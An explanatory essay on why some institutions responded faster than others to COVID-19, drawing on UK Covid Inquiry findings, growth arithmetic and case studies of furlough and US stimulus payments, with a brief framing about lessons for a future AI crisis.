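# Fast and slow institutions in the COVID-19 response, and what they suggest about an AI crisis

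## The uneven record of 2020 and how to measure speed

COVID-19 is the disease that the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes. It appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019 and reached most of the world within three months. In the UK alone just under 227,000 people died from it between March 2020 and May 2023, according to BBC News' *What is the UK Covid inquiry and how does it work?*

Public institutions responded to COVID-19 at very different speeds. Some central banks, tax agencies, vaccine designers and regulators acted within days or weeks. Other bodies, often in the same governments, took months to test people for the virus, buy protective equipment, report reliable data or revise their guidance. The reasons for the difference matter for any later emergency that leaves governments only days to months to act. An AI crisis, meaning a fast-developing emergency caused by AI systems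 or their use, would be one example.

### From Wuhan to the first vaccinations

On 31 December 2019 the Chinese authorities notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts that an alert about the illness appeared on 2 January on ProMed, a service health workers use to warn of emerging diseases. Chinese scientists had a first genome sequence on 3 January and released one publicly on 10 January, according to *Chapter 1* of the British government's technical report on the pandemic. The sequence let laboratories abroad start designing tests and vaccines before they had a sample of the virus.

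*Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reports 101,927 cases and 3,486 deaths in 94 countries by 7 March. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) dates the lockdown in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to 23–24 January, Italy's national lockdown to 9 March, India's to 24 March and South Africa's to 27 March.

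The UK government advised people on 16 March to keep their distance and to isolate if they or their household fell ill, and a mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July and went back into lockdown on 5 November. In December 2020 the UK became the first country to approve a vaccine and start a vaccination programme, by the account in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. (The Inquiry is a public investigation, under the former judge Baroness Hallett, of how the UK handled the pandemic.)

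Institutions had different jobs in the emergency. Cabinets and legislatures had to decide whether and when to restrict daily life. Scientific advisers had to work out what the virus was doing and explain it to politicians. In the UK, this was mainly the job of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which neither makes policy nor runs services. SAGE had previously advised on short, contained emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Public health agencies had to test people, trace their contacts, count cases and issue guidance. Central banks had to keep credit flowing, while finance ministries and tax agencies had to get money to firms and households. The largest British scheme, furlough, paid wages in 11.7 million jobs. Research funders and drug companies had to find treatments and vaccines, and regulators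 had to judge them in far less time than usual. Health departments had to buy masks, gowns and ventilators while other countries were trying to buy them too.

### Three lags

"How fast was the response?" is too coarse a question to compare such different jobs. Response time divides into three parts:

- **Recognition lag** is the time from a threat's first clear signs to an institution's accepting that it must act.
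- **Decision lag** is the time from that acceptance to a binding decision, such as a law, contract or authorization.
- **Delivery lag** is the time from the decision to money, goods or a service reaching the people meant to get them.

An institution can be quick at one stage and slow at another. The UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but had halted widespread community testing by March because it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, according to the Inquiry findings reported in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. The UK was also late to restrict contact that spring, but it authorized three vaccines within a year of its first case.

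The first UK lockdown illustrates this division. SAGE held a precautionary meeting on 22 January. According to the Inquiry, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the spread could leave hospitals overwhelmed. The recognition lag was therefore about seven weeks, or ten counting from the ProMed alert. The binding decision came ten days later. Delivery took almost no time, because the public itself carries out a stay-at-home order and ministers could use existing public health law. Most of the delay came before anyone in charge accepted that drastic action was necessary.

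Wales had a different problem in the autumn, when its government was slow to decide. The government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" lockdown began on 23 October. The virus was well known by then, so nearly all of the 18-day delay was decision lag.

The dates are less certain than the definitions, and recognition is the hardest of the three to date. Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported the Inquiry's finding that containment of the virus had failed by 12 March, but that the scientific experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely it had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. So some of the lag came from missing data and some from a wish not to move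 alone. Officials lacked the data because slow delivery elsewhere had left them with few tests, so a delivery lag in one institution can cause a recognition lag in another.

### The arithmetic of delay

How much a lag costs depends on how fast the problem grows. Suppose that a quantity doubles every *d* days. During a lag of *L* days it doubles *L/d* times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(*L/d*).

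If infections double every three days, they double about 4.7 times (14/3) during a two-week lag, which multiplies them by roughly 25 (2^4.7). A hundred infections at the start of the lag become about 2,500 by the end.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 week | Growth in 2 weeks | Growth in 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5-fold | 25-fold | 128-fold |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 7-fold | 18-fold |
| 7 days | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |

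The lags add up, so their growth factors multiply. At fivefold growth per week, losing a week in recognition and another in delivery allows 25-fold growth (5 × 5), the same as losing two weeks at either stage. While the growth rate stays constant, saving a day in laboratory work or distribution helps as much as saving a day in government decision-making.

Three days is a realistic doubling time for March 2020. Pellis and colleagues fitted growth curves to confirmed cases in every European country with more than 1,000 cases by 27 March, using the nine days after each country's total reached 20. Doubling times before countermeasures ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days and averaged just under three. The UK's growth rate was about 0.24 a day, which also gives a doubling time of just under three days. Because case counts depend on how many people get tested, the team also looked at Italian hospital and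 intensive care admissions, which doubled every two to three days. On 20 March the British government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days.

Most of the early literature had put the doubling time at five to seven days. As the table shows, an official who trusted the seven-day figure would expect infections to grow fourfold during a two-week delay, when they would actually grow twenty-five-fold. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in 2020 that SAGE advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible once its modellers saw a three-day doubling time in mid-March. The blog post *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) quotes this evidence.

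Governments were also acting on old information. An infected person took days to develop symptoms and more days to reach hospital, where much of the testing took place. Pellis and colleagues estimate that the effect of a new measure typically did not show in case counts for at least nine days, long enough for three doublings, or eightfold growth. When a government tried a mild measure, waited to see whether it worked and then tried a stronger one, infections could keep growing during each wait.

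The formula describes unchecked growth and is a poor forecast of deaths, as a dispute over the Inquiry's best-known figure illustrates. According to Hallett's report, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected that the executive summary had presented this modelled estimate as established fact. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist whose evidence supplied the figure, had also confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the legal order. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the wider finding that the lockdown came a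 week late.

If infections had simply doubled every three days, that week would have made a fivefold difference, or 80% fewer infections, well above the model's 48%. One likely reason for the gap is that many people had begun to avoid contact before the government told them to, so growth was already slowing. The direction of the effect is much less in doubt than its size. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a separate modelling study, moved strict restrictions only five days earlier or later than 16 March and found a major difference in case numbers.

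Other harms from delay grow differently. A household whose wage support arrives two weeks late has lost two weeks' income, which is bad, but the loss grows in proportion to the delay rather than doubling every three days. Hospital capacity has a threshold. On 20 March, SPI-M-O warned that London would very likely run out of intensive care beds by the end of the month even if ministers imposed more measures that day, because any measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. A fair comparison of institutions has to account for what was growing while each of them waited.

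### Speed and success

Lag does not measure whether an action was good. The Inquiry's first report, from July 2024, found that the UK had planned for the wrong pandemic, a mild one in which the spread of a new virus was inevitable. A government that carried out that plan on the first day could still have failed.

Quick methods also have side effects. Using existing public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, the UK's general emergency statute, allowed rapid action. But Hallett's *Module 2 Report* found that it fragmented decisions between the four nations, reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. Communications experts in the prime minister's office created the "Stay at Home" slogan without input from the health service or behavioural scientists. The slogan was very effective at getting people to comply, but it also discouraged some from seeking medical help they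 needed.

Institutions that start slowly can recover. When the Delta variant emerged in 2021, all four UK governments postponed their planned relaxations to give the vaccine rollout time to progress, a caution they had lacked a year earlier. Experience alone does not explain the change, since most of them had repeated their spring mistakes in the autumn of 2020 despite having far better data. They were also lucky with the Omicron wave, which ran from November 2021 into the following summer. Over 30,000 people with COVID-19 still died across the four nations, and Hallett judged that the result would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been weaker or the variant as severe as earlier ones. The governments had no detailed contingency plan for that case.

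### Where the evidence comes from

The UK, the US and the EU have the fullest official records of their own responses, so what we know about the lags depends heavily on those records. Auditors such as the UK's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office are good at establishing when a contract was signed, what it cost and whether the goods arrived, but they are less suited to judging what would have happened if governments had acted differently.

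Public inquiries reveal more about motives. The UK Inquiry can compel witnesses to give evidence, and it has released more than 7,000 documents from the time, including private diaries and WhatsApp messages. It had published seven reports by November 2026. Its weakness is hindsight, because a warning is much easier to notice in an archive than it was among all the other messages arriving at the time.

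In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than researchers expose similar groups to different treatment. The four nations of the UK come close to one because they faced the same virus under different governments. In Northern Ireland, the autumn 2020 restrictions lapsed for a week before ministers reinstated them. Hallett notes that the gap coincided with a 25% rise in cases, but one week in one place is not enough to rule out other causes.

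Cross-country studies have many more examples to compare but less control over the differences between them. It also matters whether speed is measured by the calendar or by the stage of the epidemic. India locked down 15 days after Italy but at a much earlier stage, with 434 confirmed cases and no deaths, compared with 7,375 cases and 366 deaths in Italy. Both countries were missing infections, however, and probably at different rates.

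Hallett's verdicts show how much speed could vary within one state. In November 2025 she summed up the response of the four UK governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". Five months later, in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she counted the vaccines among the "success stories of the pandemic". She credited decades of earlier research, existing scientific networks, temporary taskforces, the government's willingness to fund vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and a regulator ready to change its methods. Because all of these were present at once, we cannot tell from the vaccine programme alone which of them made it fast.

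## Five explanations of why some institutions were faster

Hallett's reasons for the success of the vaccine programme combine several explanations that scholars, officials and commentators have also offered for the response as a whole. This section compares five:

- **The preparation view** is that institutions were fast where systems, data, staff or science already existed.
- **The authority view** is that they were fast where a small team had a clear mandate and freedom from normal procedure.
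- **The task view** is that some tasks, such as sending money, are quicker by nature than others, such as building supply chains.
- **The loss view** is that institutions were fast where they accepted waste, fraud or failed bets in advance.
- **The attention view** is that they were fast where leaders felt pressure, gave a task priority or copied their peers.

All five explanations can be partly right, and one may explain fast decisions while another explains fast deliveries. But they lead to different advice. A government that believes the preparation view will spend money on laboratories and databases in quiet years, while one that believes the authority view will plan to appoint a strong team when a crisis begins. To choose between the explanations, we need predictions that could turn out false.

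### Preparation: what already existed

The preparation view draws on research into state capacity, a government's ability to make decisions and carry them out through its administration. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat this capacity as an investment. A state pays for tax offices, courts and records years before it sees the benefit, and a government that expects to lose power soon has little reason to fund them. In an emergency, a state can borrow money within days, but it cannot train laboratory staff or build a payroll database that quickly.

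*State, Regime, Government, and Society in COVID-19 Response* (Fenner, 2020), an early comparison of countries, found that high-capacity states, both democratic and authoritarian, had the best results by mid-March. Several East Asian governments also had recent experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Fenner thought that experience with HIV and Ebola might help some African states in the same way, even those with otherwise low capacity.

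Capacity therefore varies by function as well as by country. Economists writing for the Economics Observatory make this point, and add that many countries' results in the pandemic did not match their earlier preparedness scores. The general claim that capable states respond faster is less well supported than the specific claim that a state is faster at tasks for which it already has a working system.

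The UK Covid-19 Inquiry supports the specific claim. Its *Module 1 Report* says that containing a virus requires a system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that can expand rapidly, and that the UK had none. The UK also had no plans for emergency procurement, according to the inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). Hallett concludes there that personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks and gowns, would have reached staff faster with better plans, information and systems.

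A written plan is not enough, however. A system that staff use every day is better evidence of readiness than a document or a reputation. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the best prepared countries in the world. It had a pandemic strategy from 2011, but nobody had properly tested it, and in 2020 the government neither applied nor adapted it.

In *A lack of state capacity cannot explain our Covid failures*, Bourne (2021) rejects the preparation view. He objects that the UK government delivered furlough "swiftly and from scratch", closed large parts of the economy at very short notice and built emergency hospitals. He blames bad decisions instead, such as subsidizing indoor dining and announcing lockdowns late. He also warns that it is circular to infer a state's capacity from its pandemic record and then use that capacity to explain the record.

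Given this warning, we can test the view by listing the systems a government had working in December 2019 and checking whether the services that used them were its fastest. The view fails if bodies without such systems delivered just as fast, or if bodies with good ones were often slow. Furlough is a weaker counterexample than Bourne suggests, because the new scheme relied on an existing payroll reporting system.

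### Authority: a mandate and fewer approvals

*From Wartime to Peacetime* (Bingham, 2021) is the best-known case for the authority view. Bingham was the first chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit of industry experts and civil servants that secured vaccines for the UK. She recalls that she asked for and got a personal mandate from the prime minister when she accepted the job. Major spending proposals then went to a single committee, which included the ministers responsible for business, health, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. A team that has to persuade four departments in turn can lose weeks, since each can send the proposal back. One joint meeting removes much of that delay. Bingham stresses that only ministers committed public money, so she is arguing for fewer separate approvals, not for removing control.

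Her strongest evidence is a deal that failed. The Taskforce had found a North American company that could make protein vaccines in plants within six weeks, and the two sides had outline terms and possible sites in the north of England. Partway through the negotiations, officials insisted on the procurement rules that applied outside the pandemic and asked for thousands of forms. The deal stalled and then collapsed. Because the procedure changed while the project stayed the same, the case comes close to a test of the authority view. But it is only one case, and Bingham has an interest in how people remember it. She also thinks the deal might have survived if officials had understood the technology, which would make expertise part of the explanation.

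Carroll, Nguyen Van Tam and colleagues (2024), three of whom worked with the Taskforce, give a similar account in *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce*. They emphasize its written mission, which the chair agreed with the prime minister, and its small size, about 180 people when the first vaccine arrived. They recommend such units for new or unusual problems with a few specific goals and a limited lifetime, and warn against using them everywhere. They also claim that every feature they describe was necessary for the Taskforce's success, but a single success cannot establish that without a similar taskforce that lacked one of those features for comparison.

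Critics of administrative procedure offer a broader theory. Lawyers often defend strict rules as a way to make agencies legitimate and stop interest groups from controlling them. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley argues that the rules serve these goals less directly than lawyers assume and may even undermine them. His later essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes how each period of distrust in government has added new American procedures to the old ones. Yet the military and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, are widely trusted, though they are exempt from many of the usual rules. The Fed can change its main interest rate without the public consultation that other agencies must hold before making a rule, and courts review little of what it does.

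The economist Tyler Cowen applied a similar argument to the pandemic in an interview for *The Regulatory State Is Failing Us* (Friedersdorf, 2020). He credited the Fed with preventing a global financial crisis by acting promptly in mid-March, and contrasted it with health agencies that he said cared more about process than success. But his reasons for the Fed's success include excellent staff and higher pay as well as autonomy, so the example also supports the preparation view. Bagley similarly concedes in the Niskanen Center essay that bad decisions come more often from causes such as scarce resources, poor leadership and ill-trained staff than from a failure to follow procedure.

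Legal power can also slow a response down. In Cowen's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, developed a faulty test while legally preventing Americans from pursuing other options. The CDC's broad authority over testing made its mistake more damaging because nobody else could step in. Mechanick (2026), in *The first two eras of administrative procedure*, says it is a mistake to think that a less constrained executive is always more powerful.

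If the authority view is right, an institution should speed up when it gains an exemption and slow down when it loses one, even with the same staff and systems. A new team with a strong mandate should be fast even if it has little to build on. The view is wrong if exempt institutions were no faster than comparable ones that followed ordinary rules.

### Task: few people and no physical goods

Perhaps some institutions were faster mainly because their jobs depended on fewer things. A central bank can cut interest rates with one committee's vote, but a health department that needs gowns has to find fabric, factories, aircraft, warehouses and drivers. A problem with any of these can hold up the rest.

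Few people defend the task view as a complete explanation of 2020, but it follows from older research on how governments carry out policy. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, which had money and wide support but produced little. They put much of the blame on the number of separate agreements that it needed. Suppose that each agreement has a 95% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. A project that needs *n* agreements then stays on schedule with probability

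0.95^*n*.

That is 86% for three agreements, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty.

The development scholars Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock distinguish between the number of transactions a task involves and the judgement each one requires. Setting interest rates takes a lot of judgement but few transactions, while sending standard payments takes many transactions but little judgement. Contact tracing takes a lot of both, so it should be harder to expand quickly.

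Institutions that needed physical goods were also limited by supply. In spring 2020, a mask that went to one hospital could not go to another, and however efficient the buyers were, together they could not receive masks faster than factories made them. A finance ministry, by contrast, can pay its own citizens without taking money from another country's.

A simple formula separates the task view from its rivals. Let *T*(*g*, *k*) be the number of days that government *g* takes over task *k*, and split its logarithm into three parts:

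log *T*(*g*, *k*) = *a*(*g*) + *b*(*k*) + *c*(*g*, *k*).

Here *a* is how slow the government is at everything, *b* is how slow the task is everywhere, and *c* is whatever is particular to that government at that task. If the task view is right, most of the variation in speed comes from *b*. If generally capable states were faster, much of it comes from *a*. If the authority view or the specific version of the preparation view is right, it comes mainly from *c*, since the same government can give one team a special mandate but not another, or have a good payroll database and a poor laboratory network.

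Testing for the virus is evidence against a pure task view. The US and South Korea both detected their first cases on 20 January. South Korean officials met biomedical companies on 27 January and approved the first commercial test a week later, according to Reason's *America Wasn't Ready for Coronavirus*, while the US fell badly behind. Vaccines are even harder for the task view to explain, because they required many organizations, complicated manufacturing and the consent of regulators, yet the first ones arrived within a year. A defender of the view can reasonably reply that vaccine design is mostly laboratory and computer work by small teams, but the view only makes predictions if its defenders say in advance which tasks are easy.

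### Loss: permission to be wrong

An official under time pressure can err by acting on something that fails or by waiting too long for something that would have worked. The public usually blames officials more for the first mistake. When an official approves a harmful drug, people can identify the victims and who approved it, but it is much harder to identify the people who died while a good drug was awaiting approval.

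Suppose that an official thinks a product will fail with probability *p*. Acting brings blame *B* if the product fails, and waiting brings blame *D* if it would have worked. An official who wants to minimize expected blame acts only if

*pB* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which means *p* < *D*/(*B* + *D*).

If delay brings a tenth as much blame as failure, the official acts only when the chance of failure is below about 9% (1/11). If delay and failure would do the public equal harm, acting makes sense whenever the chance of failure is below 50%. Bingham recalls that in May 2020 the expert consensus gave the vaccine candidates a 15% chance of working, so an official with a 9% threshold would not have ordered any.

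Governments can change this calculation by agreeing beforehand that some bets will fail. Carroll and colleagues describe a "no regrets" policy of ordering more vaccine than the country might need, as insurance against failures and delays. Hallett similarly wants future governments to fund a wide range of candidates. Bingham met officials elsewhere in government who worried about how a parliamentary committee might later judge an unconventional choice. She thinks people who avoid a known short-term risk to themselves often create a larger risk for everyone else.

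The economist Alex Tabarrok made this argument throughout the pandemic, and in an interview with Lindsey (2022) he argued that risk aversion at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had cost lives. But the FDA also improvised successfully during Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate vaccines, so a fixed culture cannot explain its whole record. Klein judged in *Faint of heart* that Britain had come closest to following Tabarrok's advice. It delayed second doses, approved the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine despite problems with its data, and allowed trials that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus.

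A willingness to lose money did not guarantee speed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK wasted almost £10 billion of the roughly £14.9 billion it spent on PPE, yet many health and care workers went without adequate protection. A defender of the loss view could reply that the vaccine orders were a planned set of bets, in which one success could make up for several failures, while the PPE losses came from hurried buying. That reply needs evidence from before the outcome was known, such as a business case that stated the expected loss. Otherwise people could count waste as proof of the loss view when a project was fast and dismiss it as the wrong kind of waste when the project was slow.

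If this explanation is right, officials with written protection from blame should act sooner than officials who face the same decision without it. The explanation is wrong if such protection made no difference, or if the fastest institutions had not accepted unusual losses in advance.

### Attention: pressure, priority and copying

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments receive far more warnings than their leaders can consider. Leaders deal with a few problems at a time and leave the rest to routine. A growing problem therefore gets too little response for a while and then, once it gets leaders' attention, a very large one. Part of their evidence comes from US federal budgets, where most yearly changes are small and a few are huge, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would imply. For COVID-19, the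 theory implies a long recognition lag and then a burst of quick decisions, much like the British government's response in February and March 2020.

Leaders also copy one another, which is quick and gives some protection from blame when nobody knows what works. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found that other countries' policies strongly influenced when governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, introduced restrictions. Copying can also cause delay, because no government will act if they all share Whitty's reluctance to go first.

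Fenner argues that government agencies do not respond to a pandemic on their own and that political leaders have to direct them. Italy showed that a late start can put even a fairly capable state in serious trouble. She suggests that leaders who played down the threat may have faced close elections, had poor information or been on bad terms with their own agencies. Bourne's complaints about late decisions also fit the attention view well, although he does not use the term.

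If this view is right, a task should speed up soon after leaders take it up, whatever systems are in place. Neighbouring governments should also act on similar dates, even when their epidemics are at different stages. The view is wrong if tasks that leaders followed every day stayed slow. Researchers have to measure attention from the diaries, agendas and messages of the time, because in hindsight it is easy to assume that whatever went quickly was a priority.

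Leaders' attention is also scarce, so giving vaccines more of it leaves less for other problems. No government could have made everything fast by giving every task the same priority.

### Theories of crisis response

Research on crisis management cuts across the five explanations because it starts with what people have to do in an emergency. Arjen Boin and Paul 't Hart study crises in which a serious threat calls for urgent decisions under great uncertainty. *The Politics of Crisis Management* (2005), which they wrote with others, divides crisis leadership into several tasks: making sense of events, making and coordinating decisions, explaining the crisis to the public, ending it and accounting for what happened, and learning from it. Making sense of events is often difficult because the information is spread across different organizations, so even a well-equipped state can have a long recognition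 lag. Boin and 't Hart also point out that people far from the top make many of the important decisions. A strong mandate speeds up the response only if information from those people reaches the person or body that holds the mandate.

*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2009) examines the Incident Command System, which US emergency services use to put many organizations under one temporary chain of command. It found that good coordination depended on trust and earlier working relationships as well as formal command. By this reasoning, a new unit should be faster when its members already know and trust one another than when they are strangers, even if its legal powers are the same. Bingham's account is consistent with this. Her experts had spent decades in the industry, and she describes a high degree of trust within the team and with the companies, although she never met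 some of her senior colleagues in person.

In *The COVID-19 pandemic as a game changer for public administration and leadership?* (2021), Christopher Ansell, Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing argue for "robust governance", in which a government keeps performing its functions in turbulent times by changing how it performs them. They recommend services that can grow and shrink, early prototypes, local freedom within agreed limits, and *bricolage*, which means assembling something new from whatever is available. If they are right, the fastest bodies should be those that could recombine existing parts, whether the bodies were old or new. For example, the Vaccine Taskforce's register of trial volunteers was a new service that used the NHS website and a national network of trial researchers.

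### Where the views part

The views disagree on five points that evidence could settle.

| Question | Yes, if this view is right | No, if this view is right | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a new body be fast without inherited systems? | Authority | Preparation | Which data, staff and contracts the fast new bodies used in their first weeks |
| Could an old body be fast without special authority? | Preparation | Authority | The same body's speed under ordinary and emergency rules |
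| Did money substitute for preparation? | Loss, at least in part | Preparation | Delivery dates for buyers with similar budgets but different stocks and contracts |
| Does a given task take about as long in every country? | Task | Preparation, authority | Dates for one task across many governments |
| Did work speed up only after leaders took an interest? | Attention | Preparation | The order of events in records from the time |

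New bodies rarely start from nothing, which makes the disagreement about them hard to settle. By the time Bingham took charge, the Jenner Institute at Oxford had already designed a vaccine in 65 days, building on earlier work against MERS, another coronavirus disease. We therefore cannot conclude from the Taskforce that a mandate is enough by itself. The UK's emergency procurement systems are a clearer test, because ministers and officials created them within days and without existing plans, but equipment still reached many workers late. A new body can apparently shorten the decision lag on its own, but it may need inherited systems to shorten the delivery lag. One clear case of a new body delivering within weeks without inherited systems would refute the strict preparation view.

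It is hard to decide what counts as special authority in long-established institutions. The Fed has had its autonomy for decades and was already free from ordinary procedure, so supporters of either view can cite it. Agencies without that status are better evidence. If a tax office under ordinary rules paid people as quickly as a specially empowered unit could have, special authority was not necessary. Medicines regulators allow another comparison, because many of the same staff reviewed products before and during the emergency under different procedures.

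The British PPE record is strong evidence that money could not fully replace preparation, but we can't infer from it how much longer workers would have waited if the government had spent more carefully. How well money can replace preparation may also depend on what it buys. During a shortage, a buyer who pays more for existing masks mostly takes them from someone else, so paying more cannot work for every country at once. Paying a factory to expand before regulators approve a vaccine adds to the total supply, so it can save time for everyone.

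The order of events limits how much the attention view can explain. The Jenner team began work before the government set up the Taskforce, and British scientists had their test well before ministers treated the virus as an emergency. In both cases a small group of specialists could start with the knowledge and equipment they had. Testing the whole population also required laboratories, money and a political decision.

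## Getting money to people: existing systems against new ones

Income support is a good test of the preparation view because the last step, sending money to a bank account, card or phone, hardly varies. In spring 2020, agencies differed in the records and systems they already had. Britain and the US also each ran several schemes at once, some with good records and some with poor ones, so we can compare programmes under the same leaders in the same weeks.

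### How furlough ran on payroll data

Furlough, officially the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, paid employers 80% of the wages of staff they had sent home, up to £2,500 a month for each person. It was less new than Bourne's description of it as built "from scratch" suggests. James Harra, then chief executive of the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), uses the same phrase in the *Witness Statement of Sir James Alan Harra* (2025), but he credits the scheme's speed to HMRC's existing IT, data and staff. HMRC had no plan for such a scheme, no system designed for it and no legal power to run it. Its pandemic plan covered how to keep the tax system going if many staff fell ill.

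The most important data came from a system called Pay As You Earn Real Time Information. Whenever British employers run their payroll, they send HMRC a return that lists each employee and what that person earned. HMRC therefore already had a recent record of almost everyone in a salaried job. The scheme went from request to payment in five steps:

1. On 17 March 2020 ministers asked for a wage subsidy. Treasury and HMRC officials had advised ministers jointly on tax since 2005, so they could start work as a single team. They chose a simple rule that employers could apply using their own payroll figures.
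2. The chancellor announced the scheme on 20 March. Harra told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that consultation on a scheme of this size would normally take a year or more.
3. The Coronavirus Act of 25 March allowed the Treasury to give HMRC new functions, which it did on 15 April. HMRC had begun the design work earlier, on ministers' word that the power would follow.
4. HMRC's IT staff built the claims service in four weeks under an existing supplier contract. They normally need at least 18 months for a major project.
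5. The service opened on 20 April. Employers calculated their own claims and submitted them online. HMRC had up to 72 hours to assess each claim for fraud, with the payroll records to check it against, and then paid by bank transfer.

HMRC paid 99.5% of claims within six working days, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). The first employers therefore had their money by about 28 April, 39 days after the announcement. The scheme eventually paid out £70 billion.

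Other explanations for this case may also be partly right. Harra calls the simplicity of the scheme critical, and HMRC knowingly accepted more fraud and error than usual. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) gives HMRC's later estimate of this fraud and error as £4.5 billion of the £96.9 billion paid across furlough and the scheme for the self-employed. But the simplicity depended on payroll records. Without them, HMRC would have had to investigate each employer or trust the employer's own count of its staff.

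### People without a record

HMRC's scheme for the self-employed can be compared with furlough, which the same agency ran. The chancellor announced the self-employed scheme on 26 March and it opened 48 days later, on 13 May, whereas furlough took 31 days. For self-employed workers, HMRC had only annual tax returns, the latest covering the year to April 2019. Furlough had fresher data and opened faster, as the preparation view predicts, but it also started earlier, and the two schemes competed for some of the same staff.

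Data also determined who could get help at all. The National Audit Office put the number of people who were ineligible for both schemes at up to 2.9 million. Ministers excluded about 1.6 million of them by choice, for example because they had trading profits above £50,000 or earned less than half their income from self-employment. The other 1.3 million missed out because HMRC had no record that it could use to verify a claim:

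- About 700,000 were company directors who paid themselves in dividends. A tax return often gives one total for dividends, so HMRC could not separate a director's pay from the income on ordinary shares.
- About 400,000 were freelancers or short-term workers who were not on a payroll at the right time.
- About 200,000 had recently become self-employed and had not yet filed a return.

These are outside estimates, and some of the people counted would not have needed support. The last group could easily have been larger, but lockdown began only two months after the January deadline for tax returns, so relatively few people had started a business since the last batch of returns.

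Furlough's cut-off date caused a similar problem. At first, an employee qualified only if HMRC had received a payroll return for them by 28 February. This excluded someone who started work in mid-February and was first due to be paid in March. HMRC later moved the date to 19 March, the day before the announcement, when nobody could yet have invented employees in order to claim. Harra recalls that this brought in more than 400,000 extra people, while the audit office reports at least 200,000. He conceded that, with hindsight, HMRC could have used the later date from the start, so part of the gap came from a hurried design choice.

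According to counsel's summary of his evidence, Tim Leunig, an economist who had advised the chancellor, told the Inquiry that planning was unnecessary and even harmful, and that furlough proved it. Harra agreed in part, because nobody knows what the next economic shock will look like and a scheme designed in advance might not fit it. But an agency that expects to run one can obtain legal powers and better data beforehand. HMRC had no power to investigate furlough claims until July 2020, though Harra doubts that this made a material difference. Since April 2025, tax returns have collected more detail on dividends and on when people start and stop being self-employed.

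Existing schemes, like existing data, seem to have saved time. The audit office compared the UK with nine other rich countries. Most had started their job support sooner than the UK, and eight already had a scheme they could adapt. But five of those eight set up a new one, so part of the benefit may have come from experience of running such schemes.

### Three American routes

The CARES Act, which President Trump signed on 27 March 2020, started several US programmes on the same day. They distributed money by three routes.

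The government reached households fastest through the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Most adults were due $1,200, plus $500 for each child. The IRS had recent tax returns for most of them, often with the bank details it had used to pay a refund. The first payments arrived around 11 April, about two weeks after the law passed. By the end of May, the government had made about 160 million payments worth almost $270 billion.

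The IRS also had practice from 2008, when it sent stimulus payments over three months in an order based on Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. Equitable Growth's *Getting cash transfer payments to recipients faster boosts household spending* reports that households paid at the earliest date raised their spending over the next four weeks by twice as much as those paid later. In 2020, people without bank details on file waited for a cheque or a prepaid card, and those who had filed no tax return often had to register. In September the IRS was still writing to about nine million people who might not have received a payment.

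Unemployment benefits reached people more slowly because each state runs its own system. Claims rose from fewer than 1 million in February to nearly 19 million in April, according to *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The CARES Act added $600 a week to every benefit until the end of July. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which paid roughly $130 billion in total to self-employed people, gig workers and others the ordinary system did not cover.

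The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took 25 days on average to start paying the $600 supplement and 38 days to start paying the new benefit. The same offices ran both, but the supplement was a flat addition to payments they were already calculating, while the new benefit required them to assess people for whom they had no employer wage reports. British officials had the same trouble with the self-employed.

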